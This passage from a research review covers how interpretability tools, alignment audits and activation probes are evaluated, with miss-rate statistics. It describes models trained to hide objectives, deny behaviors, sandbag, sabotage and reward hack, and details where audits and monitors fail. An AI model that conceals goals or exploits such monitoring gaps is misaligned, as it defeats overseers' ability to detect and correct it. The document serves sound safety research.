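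Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known IOI circuit and checked how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. A perfect score is 1, and guessing should give 0.5. EAP-IG, the best method overall on CMD and CPR, scored 0.71. The method that measures each connection's effect exactly, without the gradient shortcut, had the best CMD on GPT-2 (0.02) but scored 0.28 on this test. The researchers suspect that they ran this slow method on too few examples. They also note that it tests connections one at a time, so it can miss effects that appear only when several change together.

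### Many circuits fit the same behavior

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behavior, whether the behavior is confined to it, and whether it has unnecessary parts. They tested six circuits from the literature. The circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand fitted the criteria well, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

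But a circuit that passes such tests may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. In all cases, more than one explanation met the field's criteria. Several circuits reproduced the behavior, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network.

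Larger models can also have multiple circuits for the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for copying a sequence of tokens. The prompts differed only in how common their tokens were. Circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but each worked about as well on the other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the token-frequency groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on the same kind of token also produced different circuits.

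Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable versions of a single mechanism. That is reassuring for copying, and their tests did detect a difference in small transformers they had trained to use two separate mechanisms. But Méloux and colleagues found that different algorithms can fit the same behavior equally well, so a developer who reports a harmless explanation hasn't ruled out a less harmless one.

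The Pythia study found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components (node level), instead of only the connections that the search had selected (edge level), raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The IOI circuit, however, scored lower at the node level than at the edge level, so readers have no standard correction to apply.

### Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

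All the circuits so far explain one narrow task. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that draws a diagram of the model's computation for an individual prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. It works as follows:

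1. The researchers train a relative of the sparse dictionary, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the output of the model's MLP layers. The one for Haiku has 30 million features.
2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers and keep the original attention layers. They call the result the replacement model.
3. For a given prompt, they fix the attention patterns at their original values and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. These corrections are called error nodes, and nobody can interpret them.
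4. They draw an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each feature, input token or error node contributes to later features and to the output. Then they prune the minor parts.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features lead to "Austin". The researchers tested this by suppressing the Texas features in Haiku itself and activating California features instead. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

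The most direct test of a replacement model is to run it without corrections and check whether it predicts the same next token as the original. The widely quoted result, a match on 50% of prompts, is for an 18-layer research model, not Haiku. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted with at least 80% confidence, which makes it harder, and tokens that the original got wrong, which may make it easier. Haiku's transcoder had almost twice the reconstruction error (21.7% against 11.5%), so there is no reason to assume that it would also reach 50%.

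The error nodes guarantee that the local version's output matches the original's exactly, so Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the graph consists of corrections. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or input tokens instead of error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the input to the output without passing through an error node.

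The replacement score is stricter because errors accumulate along a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from features and tokens, completeness is 0.80, but a two-step path is free of errors only 64% of the time (0.8²), and a five-step path 33%. In an example graph for the research model, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, which makes paths longer, completeness was almost the same (0.78) but replacement fell to 0.37.

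Pruning a graph lowers its completeness. In one example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55, the default setting, reduced its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. The simplified diagrams in the published case studies are smaller still, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts such as "this is a math problem".

Neither score measures what the method leaves out by design. Wang and colleagues explained attention heads but not MLP layers, while attribution graphs explain MLP layers but not attention patterns. When Haiku was asked in which year World War II ended and chose option B, 1945, the graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that step happens in the attention patterns. A team at Fudan University has since built replacement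 models that include attention, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* makes them available for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

A graph can also describe a mechanism that the original model doesn't use. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the local replacement model and made the same change in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

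Scores with the same name are not always comparable across papers. Completeness in Anthropic's method differs from Wang's completeness, which concerns backup components. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses both of Anthropic's score names, but its scores count only features assigned to a labelled group, so ungrouped features lower the result.

### Insight on a quarter of the prompts

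Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They describe the examples in the paper as successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and say that even these show only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Such figures are rare, and without this one a reader would badly misjudge the method, because the paper's case studies all worked. A method that succeeds on a quarter of prompts needs about 40 attempts to produce ten good examples, and one that succeeds on 1% needs about 1,000, but papers presenting only those ten examples could look the same. Follow-up experiments on the chosen cases can show that a particular explanation holds up, but they don't measure how often the method finds one.

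The quarter also puts a limit on what a developer can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism that is active on a certain prompt. Suppose also that the method would reveal it a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the graph shows nothing suspicious, the probability falls to

0.10 × 0.75 / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 7.7%

Studying more prompts would help less than one might hope, because whatever hides the mechanism on one prompt, such as its location in the attention patterns, will probably hide it on others. Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that a failure to find problems would be only weak evidence of safety, and that the method would very likely miss important computations.

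The figure is rough, though. The researchers say it's hard to quantify precisely, and they don't give the number of prompts, how they chose them or a definition of "satisfying". They presumably tried prompts they thought would suit the method, so the share for ordinary conversations could be lower. A developer could get a better estimate by drawing 200 prompts at random from real use, writing down in advance what counts as an explanation, and having someone outside the team judge the results. If 50 of the 200 succeeded, the 95% margin of error would be about six percentage points. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person usually understands a graph within one to two hours, so studying 200 graphs would take 200–400 hours, not counting follow-up experiments.

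### Explanations that have to prove something

Gross and colleagues (2024) set a much stricter standard in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, giving an explanation credit only for the performance it helps to prove. They write a program, called the verifier, that uses the model's weights and the explanation to compute an accuracy the model is guaranteed to reach on a stated set of inputs.

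"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. Suppose there are four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Running all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the model. If the explanation is that the attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, a verifier can instead use the weights to check how much more attention the larger number gets in each of the 64² = 4,096 pairs, and whether the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. This is far less work, but the verifier has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. If the model gets 99% right and the verifier can guarantee only 60%, the explanation is missing something or the proof is a poor use of it.

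A proof of a model's accuracy can be judged by the accuracy it guarantees and the amount of computation it needs. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that better understanding of the model makes proofs shorter, and that more faithful explanations give guarantees closer to the true accuracy. The guarantee applies to the intact model, so it doesn't depend on whether signals are replaced with zeros, averages or resampled values. It also matters less if several explanations fit, because if two explanations both prove 95% accuracy, the model is at least 95% accurate whichever one is right.

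The method is far from usable on a commercial model. The transformers studied had only one layer and no MLPs, and even there the researchers could not significantly shorten the part of the proof that deals with what the attention head copies. The main obstacle is small errors without recognisable structure. In practice these errors partly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the case where they all add up. If each layer could at worst double an error, 18 layers could multiply it by about 260,000, and the guaranteed accuracy would soon be worthless. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead of the worst case, which might scale better but would no longer give a proof.

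*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the approach can grade explanations from any source. For safety, the first difficulty would be deciding what to prove, because "never deceives the user" is harder to define for every input than "outputs the largest number."

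## How often audits miss behaviors planted on purpose

Variance explained and faithfulness measure how closely a tool's account of a model matches the model, not how likely an investigator using the tool is to miss a dangerous behavior. To measure that likelihood, researchers test investigators on models with known behaviors. One team trains a behavior into a model and often also trains the model to deny it. A second team, which doesn't know what the behavior is, investigates with a fixed set of tools and a time limit. The miss rate is the share of planted behaviors the second team fails to identify. If some of the models have no planted behavior, the exercise also gives a false positive rate.

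### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind, which they called an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden objective was to do whatever reward models rate highly, even when the rating is a mistake. (A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training.) According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, such as rating recipes higher if they include chocolate and rating answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. To win, an auditor had to identify the hidden objective, not just some of the biased behaviors.

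*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated a model with a planted objective, and three found it. Their methods included behavioral tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data, since the one team without them failed. So the result is weak evidence for interpretability tools on their own. With only four teams and one planted objective, it also can't show how often such teams would miss other objectives.

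People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to play it repeatedly. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent won 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents won 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on a new game. Another agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model, found 7 of 10 other planted behaviors, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

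A real audit may have no incriminating documents to search for, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, could help agents find the cause of a planted behavior without the training data. Anthropic reports that agents with these autoencoders identified the cause in 12–15% of audits, which means they missed it in 85–88%. Agents without them identified it in under 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools.

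Even the 12–15% may be optimistic for an unfamiliar model. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, a hint that an auditor who doesn't know the answer wouldn't have. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through the model instead, the explanations mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The autoencoders also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual habits.

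More access didn't always help. Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search all the training data. The fictional study was in the first stage, but the agents with full access mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to be.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* broadens the test to 14 behaviors, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of a Llama model for each behavior, 56 in all. Half learned the behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

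The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behavior. Each configuration went through 16 audits of each model, or 896 in total. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Found | Missed |
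|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the chat, with a helper model | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Starting the target's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% | 77.7% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering a question, which can reveal things it learned to hide in conversation. The helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. Without the helper, this tool and the two below it in the table were no better than plain chat.

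None of the three best tools uses the model's internal activations. The five that do are sparse dictionaries, two kinds of steering, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) and the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer as though it were the last one. These five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training.

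How the researchers trained the target model mattered as much as the tool. With the same behaviors and tools, and averaged over all configurations, agents missed the behavior in 48.7% of audits of the easiest group (trained on documents, with weaker concealment) and 77.8% of audits of the hardest (trained on conversations, with stronger concealment). A miss rate therefore means little without a description of how the developer trained the test models.

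### When a useful clue doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues first checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behavior, using a subset of the models. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion without the helper, the agent never tried it. In other audits, the tool distracted the agent. Steering the target towards honesty made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them.

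An agent can also see the right clue and fail to infer the planted behavior. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The dictionary showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Dictionaries did help with another model, which had a hidden bias against AI regulation. They raised the number of successful audits from 1 to 8 out of 16, though audits with three other tools succeeded 14 or 15 times.

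A developer's report that its dictionary contains a feature for some kind of misconduct doesn't establish that its auditors would have noticed the misconduct. They would have to find the feature among thousands of others, understand it and follow it up. Better agents may miss such misconduct less often, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, but a developer can measure how often it is missed only by running whole audits.

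### Flagging innocent models

An auditor who reports a planted behavior in every model will never miss a model that has one. *AuditBench* does little to penalise this, because every target has a planted behavior and an auditor loses nothing for nine wrong guesses out of ten.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of their abilities, and also recognize models that weren't. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged the other three models. In a second phase they could also train the models, which exposed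 the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

Anthropic did better in an easier test of the audits it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a researcher who had two hours to judge all five models correctly identified every one.

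The automated agent's reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged individual transcripts of sabotage by the other two, but these got lost in its summaries of thousands of transcripts. The researcher found both saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A developer who replaces the human reader with the agent's summary can't claim the same result.

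### What a perfect score rules out

Finding three saboteurs out of three is a miss rate of 0%, but a rather poor auditor could also manage it by luck. Suppose the true miss rate is *m* and the audits are independent. The chance of finding all *n* planted behaviors is then (1 − *m*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *m* at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

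For 14 behaviors found out of 14, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/14) = 19%. An auditor who misses nearly one behavior in five would still get a perfect score about once in 20 attempts. To find how many test models a limit of 1% needs, solve for *n*:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

So an auditor would have to find 299 planted behaviors without missing any. A quick approximation for perfect scores is 3/*n*.

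If the auditor misses *k* behaviors, the limit is the value of *m* at which the chance of *k* or fewer misses is 5%:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *m*^*i* (1 − *m*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

| Result | Observed miss rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 found (Anthropic's saboteurs) | 0% | 63% |
| 7 of 10 found (Anthropic's conversation agent) | 30% | 61% |
| 14 of 14 found | 0% | 19% |
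| 59 of 59 found | 0% | 5% |
| 299 of 299 found | 0% | 1% |
| 472 of 473 found | 0.2% | 1% |

The same formula applies to false positives. Anthropic's auditor cleared both benign models, but a sample of two is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 78%. Taylor and colleagues also say that their ten models (including five from a trial game) and single team of auditors were too small a sample to estimate detection rates.

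The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. The 56 models in *AuditBench* have only 14 different behaviors. If an auditor found all 56, the limit would seem to be 5%, but if the four versions of a behavior are always found or missed together, there are effectively 14 tests and the limit is 19%. Repeating audits of the same model helps even less. With 896 audits, the plain-chat success rate of 35.5% is accurate to about three percentage points for those 56 models, but it is a poor guide to the rate for a fifteenth behavior because success varied widely between behaviors. The plain-chat agent found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits and the habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64.

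Making 299 test models is probably feasible, since Sheshadri and colleagues automated most of the work. Thinking of 299 distinct behaviors would be harder. But researchers don't need that many while audits miss at least 42% of planted behaviors, because a few dozen models are enough to show a miss rate that high.

### Small networks with known mechanisms

To count missed mechanisms instead of missed behaviors, researchers need networks whose internal workings they chose themselves.

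In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Every step of the program has a known place in the network, so a researcher can check whether an interpretability method finds it. But most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and its features don't overlap as they do in trained models. Lindner and colleagues also expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way.

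In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers that look more natural but still have known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the network. Then they ran the program and the network on two inputs, copied the signal at one step from one run into the other, and trained the network to give the same altered answer as the program. To force the computation into the assigned components, they also swapped signals in the other components and penalised the network if its answer changed.

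They used 16 of these networks to compare five methods of searching for circuits, scoring each method by the probability that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. A method called ACDC, which intervenes on connections and measures the change in output, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (*p* ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, which mostly used circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found no significant difference between the two. Testing against known circuits can therefore reveal differences that comparisons with human explanations haven't shown. The score isn't a miss rate, which would require fixing a cutoff and counting the real connections below it.

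The networks are tiny, and each runs a single algorithm. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on them won't give faithful results in large models either. This is plausible but not certain, because the way they built the networks may have put some methods at a disadvantage. Edge attribution patching, which relies on gradients, did badly, and the researchers noticed unusually small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained them to perfect scores. There is also some doubt about which components belong to each circuit, because components outside the supposed circuit affected the output when the researchers replaced signals with zeros instead of averages.

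### Are planted behaviors like natural ones?

The main objection to all these tests is that the behaviors developers worry about most would arise by accident in ordinary training, and planted behaviors may be easier to find, or just different. The statistics above don't account for this difference. If an auditor found all 299 behaviors planted with one recipe, the 1% limit would apply only to behaviors planted with that recipe.

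There is good evidence that some planted behaviors are too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 test models with planted properties, such as a belief in false facts. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random texts, averaged the differences between their activations on the first five tokens, and decoded the result into words. For a model trained to love cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the texts were unrelated to cats. An agent with this information was over 30 times better at identifying details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models.

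Minder and colleagues think the traces come from training on many examples with one theme. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the traces, but the model then sometimes learned the planted behavior less well. Such mixing may be one reason the *AuditBench* models trained on conversations, half of which were ordinary, were harder to audit than those trained on documents, but the two groups differ in other ways.

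Planting a behavior can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 small models with hidden decision rules in *How to train your model organism* (2026) and found that the training used to plant the rules had damaged the models' conversation and reasoning. They then retrained the models by a gentler method. The logit lens improved most at helping an agent work out the rule where general ability recovered most. Across 19 models from another collection, the logit lens worked better on models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). These are correlations in models with one or two billion parameters, but they suggest that a tool can fail a test because the test model is damaged.

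Some models may barely show the behavior planted in them. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) filtered the smaller Qwen models released with *AuditBench* by how clearly they showed their behavior, and tested their method on seven. If an auditor finds nothing in a model that barely shows its behavior, the benchmark would count a miss even though the auditor may be partly right.

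Defenders of planted behaviors argue that nothing else provides known answers to check an audit against, and that varying the training shows how much the results depend on it. They don't claim that the behaviors are realistic, and Anthropic calls its auditing game a toy model of misalignment. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of models because nobody knows which kind is most like future ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that planted sandbagging could be harder to detect than the natural kind, since a model trained directly to underperform doesn't have to reason about it in writing, where an auditor could read it.

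Kane and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether results from planted behaviors transfer to unplanted ones. They train a small part of a model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior, expecting a model that already has the behavior to learn it sooner. This distinguished all seven *AuditBench* models, which have planted behaviors, from the original Qwen model. They then tested behaviors that nobody had planted. One version of Qwen sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. After training 5% of the adjustable parameters, its score for this behavior was 64% of its score after training all of them. The corresponding figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in the model. A test for expressions of distress in Google's Gemma 3 also worked.

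This shows that one method can work on both planted and natural behaviors. But Kane and colleagues knew what to look for, and two natural cases are far too few to estimate a miss rate. They also didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

Researchers could get a larger set of known flaws for testing audits by measuring natural flaws instead of planting them. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 models that other people had adapted and used 1,523 test prompts to measure how each had become safer or riskier than its original. They then trained add-on modules that make a model describe such changes in itself, and these also worked on models and types of risk that weren't in the training data. They trained the modules on unplanned changes, so their result doesn't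 show that success on planted behaviors carries over to unplanned ones. But a developer could use the same kind of data to count how many measured changes an auditing tool misses. The count would include only flaws that ordinary test prompts can reveal, and auditors need interpretability tools most for flaws that those prompts don't reveal.

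## Error rates of monitors that read activations

A developer can run a probe on every transcript a model produces, because the model has already computed the activations the probe reads. Google DeepMind has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini for this reason. Probe failures are also easier to state than those of other interpretability tools. Once the developer picks a threshold, each probe score becomes a yes or a no that is either right or wrong, whereas someone has to interpret a dictionary feature or a circuit diagram.

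Recall is the share of bad transcripts that the probe flags, or one minus the miss rate. The false positive rate here is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, and a probe that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate, typically at 1%, and report recall at that rate.

The choice of threshold depends on which errors the developer most wants to avoid. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors in detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity.

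### One bad transcript in 10,000

Suppose a probe has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. A developer runs it on a million transcripts, of which one in 10,000 is bad:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At ten minutes per transcript, reading all 10,094 flagged transcripts would take about 1,700 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Demonstrating a rate that low would require testing the monitor on more than 30,000 harmless transcripts without a false alarm, by the 3/*n* approximation for perfect scores.

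The developer can also pass the alarms to a more expensive check. If that check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, it would leave 90 real alarms and 100 false ones, and miss another five bad transcripts. The mistakes will probably overlap, since some harmless transcripts look bad to both checks. Kramár and colleagues tried a related arrangement in which the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read the prompt. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide.

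### What an AUROC of 0.98 can hide

Many papers summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold chosen or the share of transcripts that are bad, so a developer can't use it to work out how many alarms to expect.

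Here are two invented probes that both have an AUROC of 0.98:

- Probe A gives all bad transcripts the same high score, but 2% of harmless transcripts score higher still.
- Probe B scores 96% of bad transcripts above every harmless one. It can't distinguish the other 4% from harmless transcripts at all (0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98).

On the million transcripts above, probe B can catch 96 of the 100 bad ones without any false alarms, while probe A can't catch any without raising about 20,000 false alarms.

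Real probes can perform much like probe A. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had nine models carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as corrupted files and tight quotas, and looked for misleading reports to the user. They then replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained probes on its activations. The AUROC was 0.979, but recall was 56.8% at a 2% false positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%. Applied to the million transcripts, the stricter threshold would catch about 19 of the 100 bad ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

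### Goodfire's reward hacking probes

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes one of the most prominent recent claims for probes as monitors. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what the developer wanted, for example by stealing the answer key. Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of the runs. This count included runs in which a model reasoned about hidden tests or copied a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem itself.

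The researchers used simple synthetic examples of code to find an internal signal for this. They subtracted one average activation from another to get a direction *w*, then scored each new activation *h* by *w*·*h*, which measures how far it extends in that direction. They also looked for the internet texts that activated the signal most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information in its output. These texts are decent evidence of what the direction represents, but they don't provide an error rate.

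According to Goodfire, the probes detect the signal "quite effectively", catch hacks that language models reading the written reasoning miss, and generalize well beyond their training data. The summary of results gives no recall or false positive rate for any of these claims, so they are consistent with a wide range of error rates. For example, if a text monitor caught 90 of 100 hacks and a probe caught 60, including 5 that the monitor missed, it would be true that the probe catches hacks the monitor misses. Using both would raise the total to 95, but the probe alone would be much worse than the monitor, and its false positive rate could be anything.

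The high rate of hacking makes a probe's alarms look more reliable than they would be where hacks are rarer. If half of all runs contain a hack, 99% of the alarms from a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate are correct, compared with under 1% in the example of one bad transcript in 10,000. The high rate also leaves few harmless runs for measuring false positives. Out of 1,000 runs with a 96% hacking rate, only 40 are harmless, and a probe that flags none of those 40 could still have a false positive rate of up to 7% (1 − 0.05^(1/40)). These problems matter when someone quotes the result for a deployed model that rarely misbehaves, but they don't count against Goodfire's main proposal, which is to monitor training runs, where hacks are common and false alarms do little harm.

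A monitor used during training also has to keep working as the model changes. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) reports that a monitor prepared on an earlier version of a coding model, without any model-generated examples of reward hacking, still detected the behavior after further training had made it more common. However, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that training a model against a detector can weaken the detector.

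### Do probes beat monitors that read text?

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports results for text monitors on its MALT dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts. The best monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. With access to the models' written reasoning where it was available, they caught 80–90% of cases at a 5% false positive rate. At that rate, a million mostly harmless transcripts would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

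The most favorable comparison for probes comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labeled for whether they contained a lie, then tested the probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. After each step an agent took, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

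On one set of scenarios, SHADE-Arena, the best AUROC was 0.987 for probes and 0.977 for text monitors. The gap was much larger for recall on steps after the side task began. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe for Qwen3.5-397B had recall 25–28 percentage points higher than a monitor based on Kimi K3.

The text monitors saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning, which METR found to be key to detecting sandbagging. Monitors based on Claude and GPT models did worse than they might have because their providers blocked many requests. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used for the test, so the 1% false alarm rate might not hold on new data. That rate is per step, not per transcript, so if errors were independent, a harmless run of 50 steps would raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The researchers acknowledge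 that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly lower weighted error rate than any probe (2.0%, against 2.6% for the probe the researchers selected), but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. For a developer with hundreds of millions of transcripts to check, the difference in cost could easily outweigh the difference in error rate.

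### Apollo's 96% and a mistake in the threshold

Apollo Research published one of the best-known deception probes in 2025. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained it on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes how they then tested it on models that deceived without such instructions, for example about insider trading. They reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate.

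Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute later repeated the work in *Did you lie?*. They could reproduce the 96% recall on Apollo's role-playing dataset only by copying what looked like a mistake in the released code. The probe's score for a response is the average over its tokens, so the threshold should be the level that 1% of harmless responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all responses and used the level that 1% of tokens exceed. With the threshold corrected, recall fell to 73.2%.

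Pooling tokens across responses can make a threshold too low. In an invented example, 98 harmless responses have 500 tokens each and low scores, and two other harmless responses have five tokens each and high scores. The two short responses supply only 10 of the 49,010 tokens, or 0.02%, so they hardly affect a threshold based on tokens. But they are 2% of the responses, and both can score above it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that recall was very sensitive to how they set the threshold.

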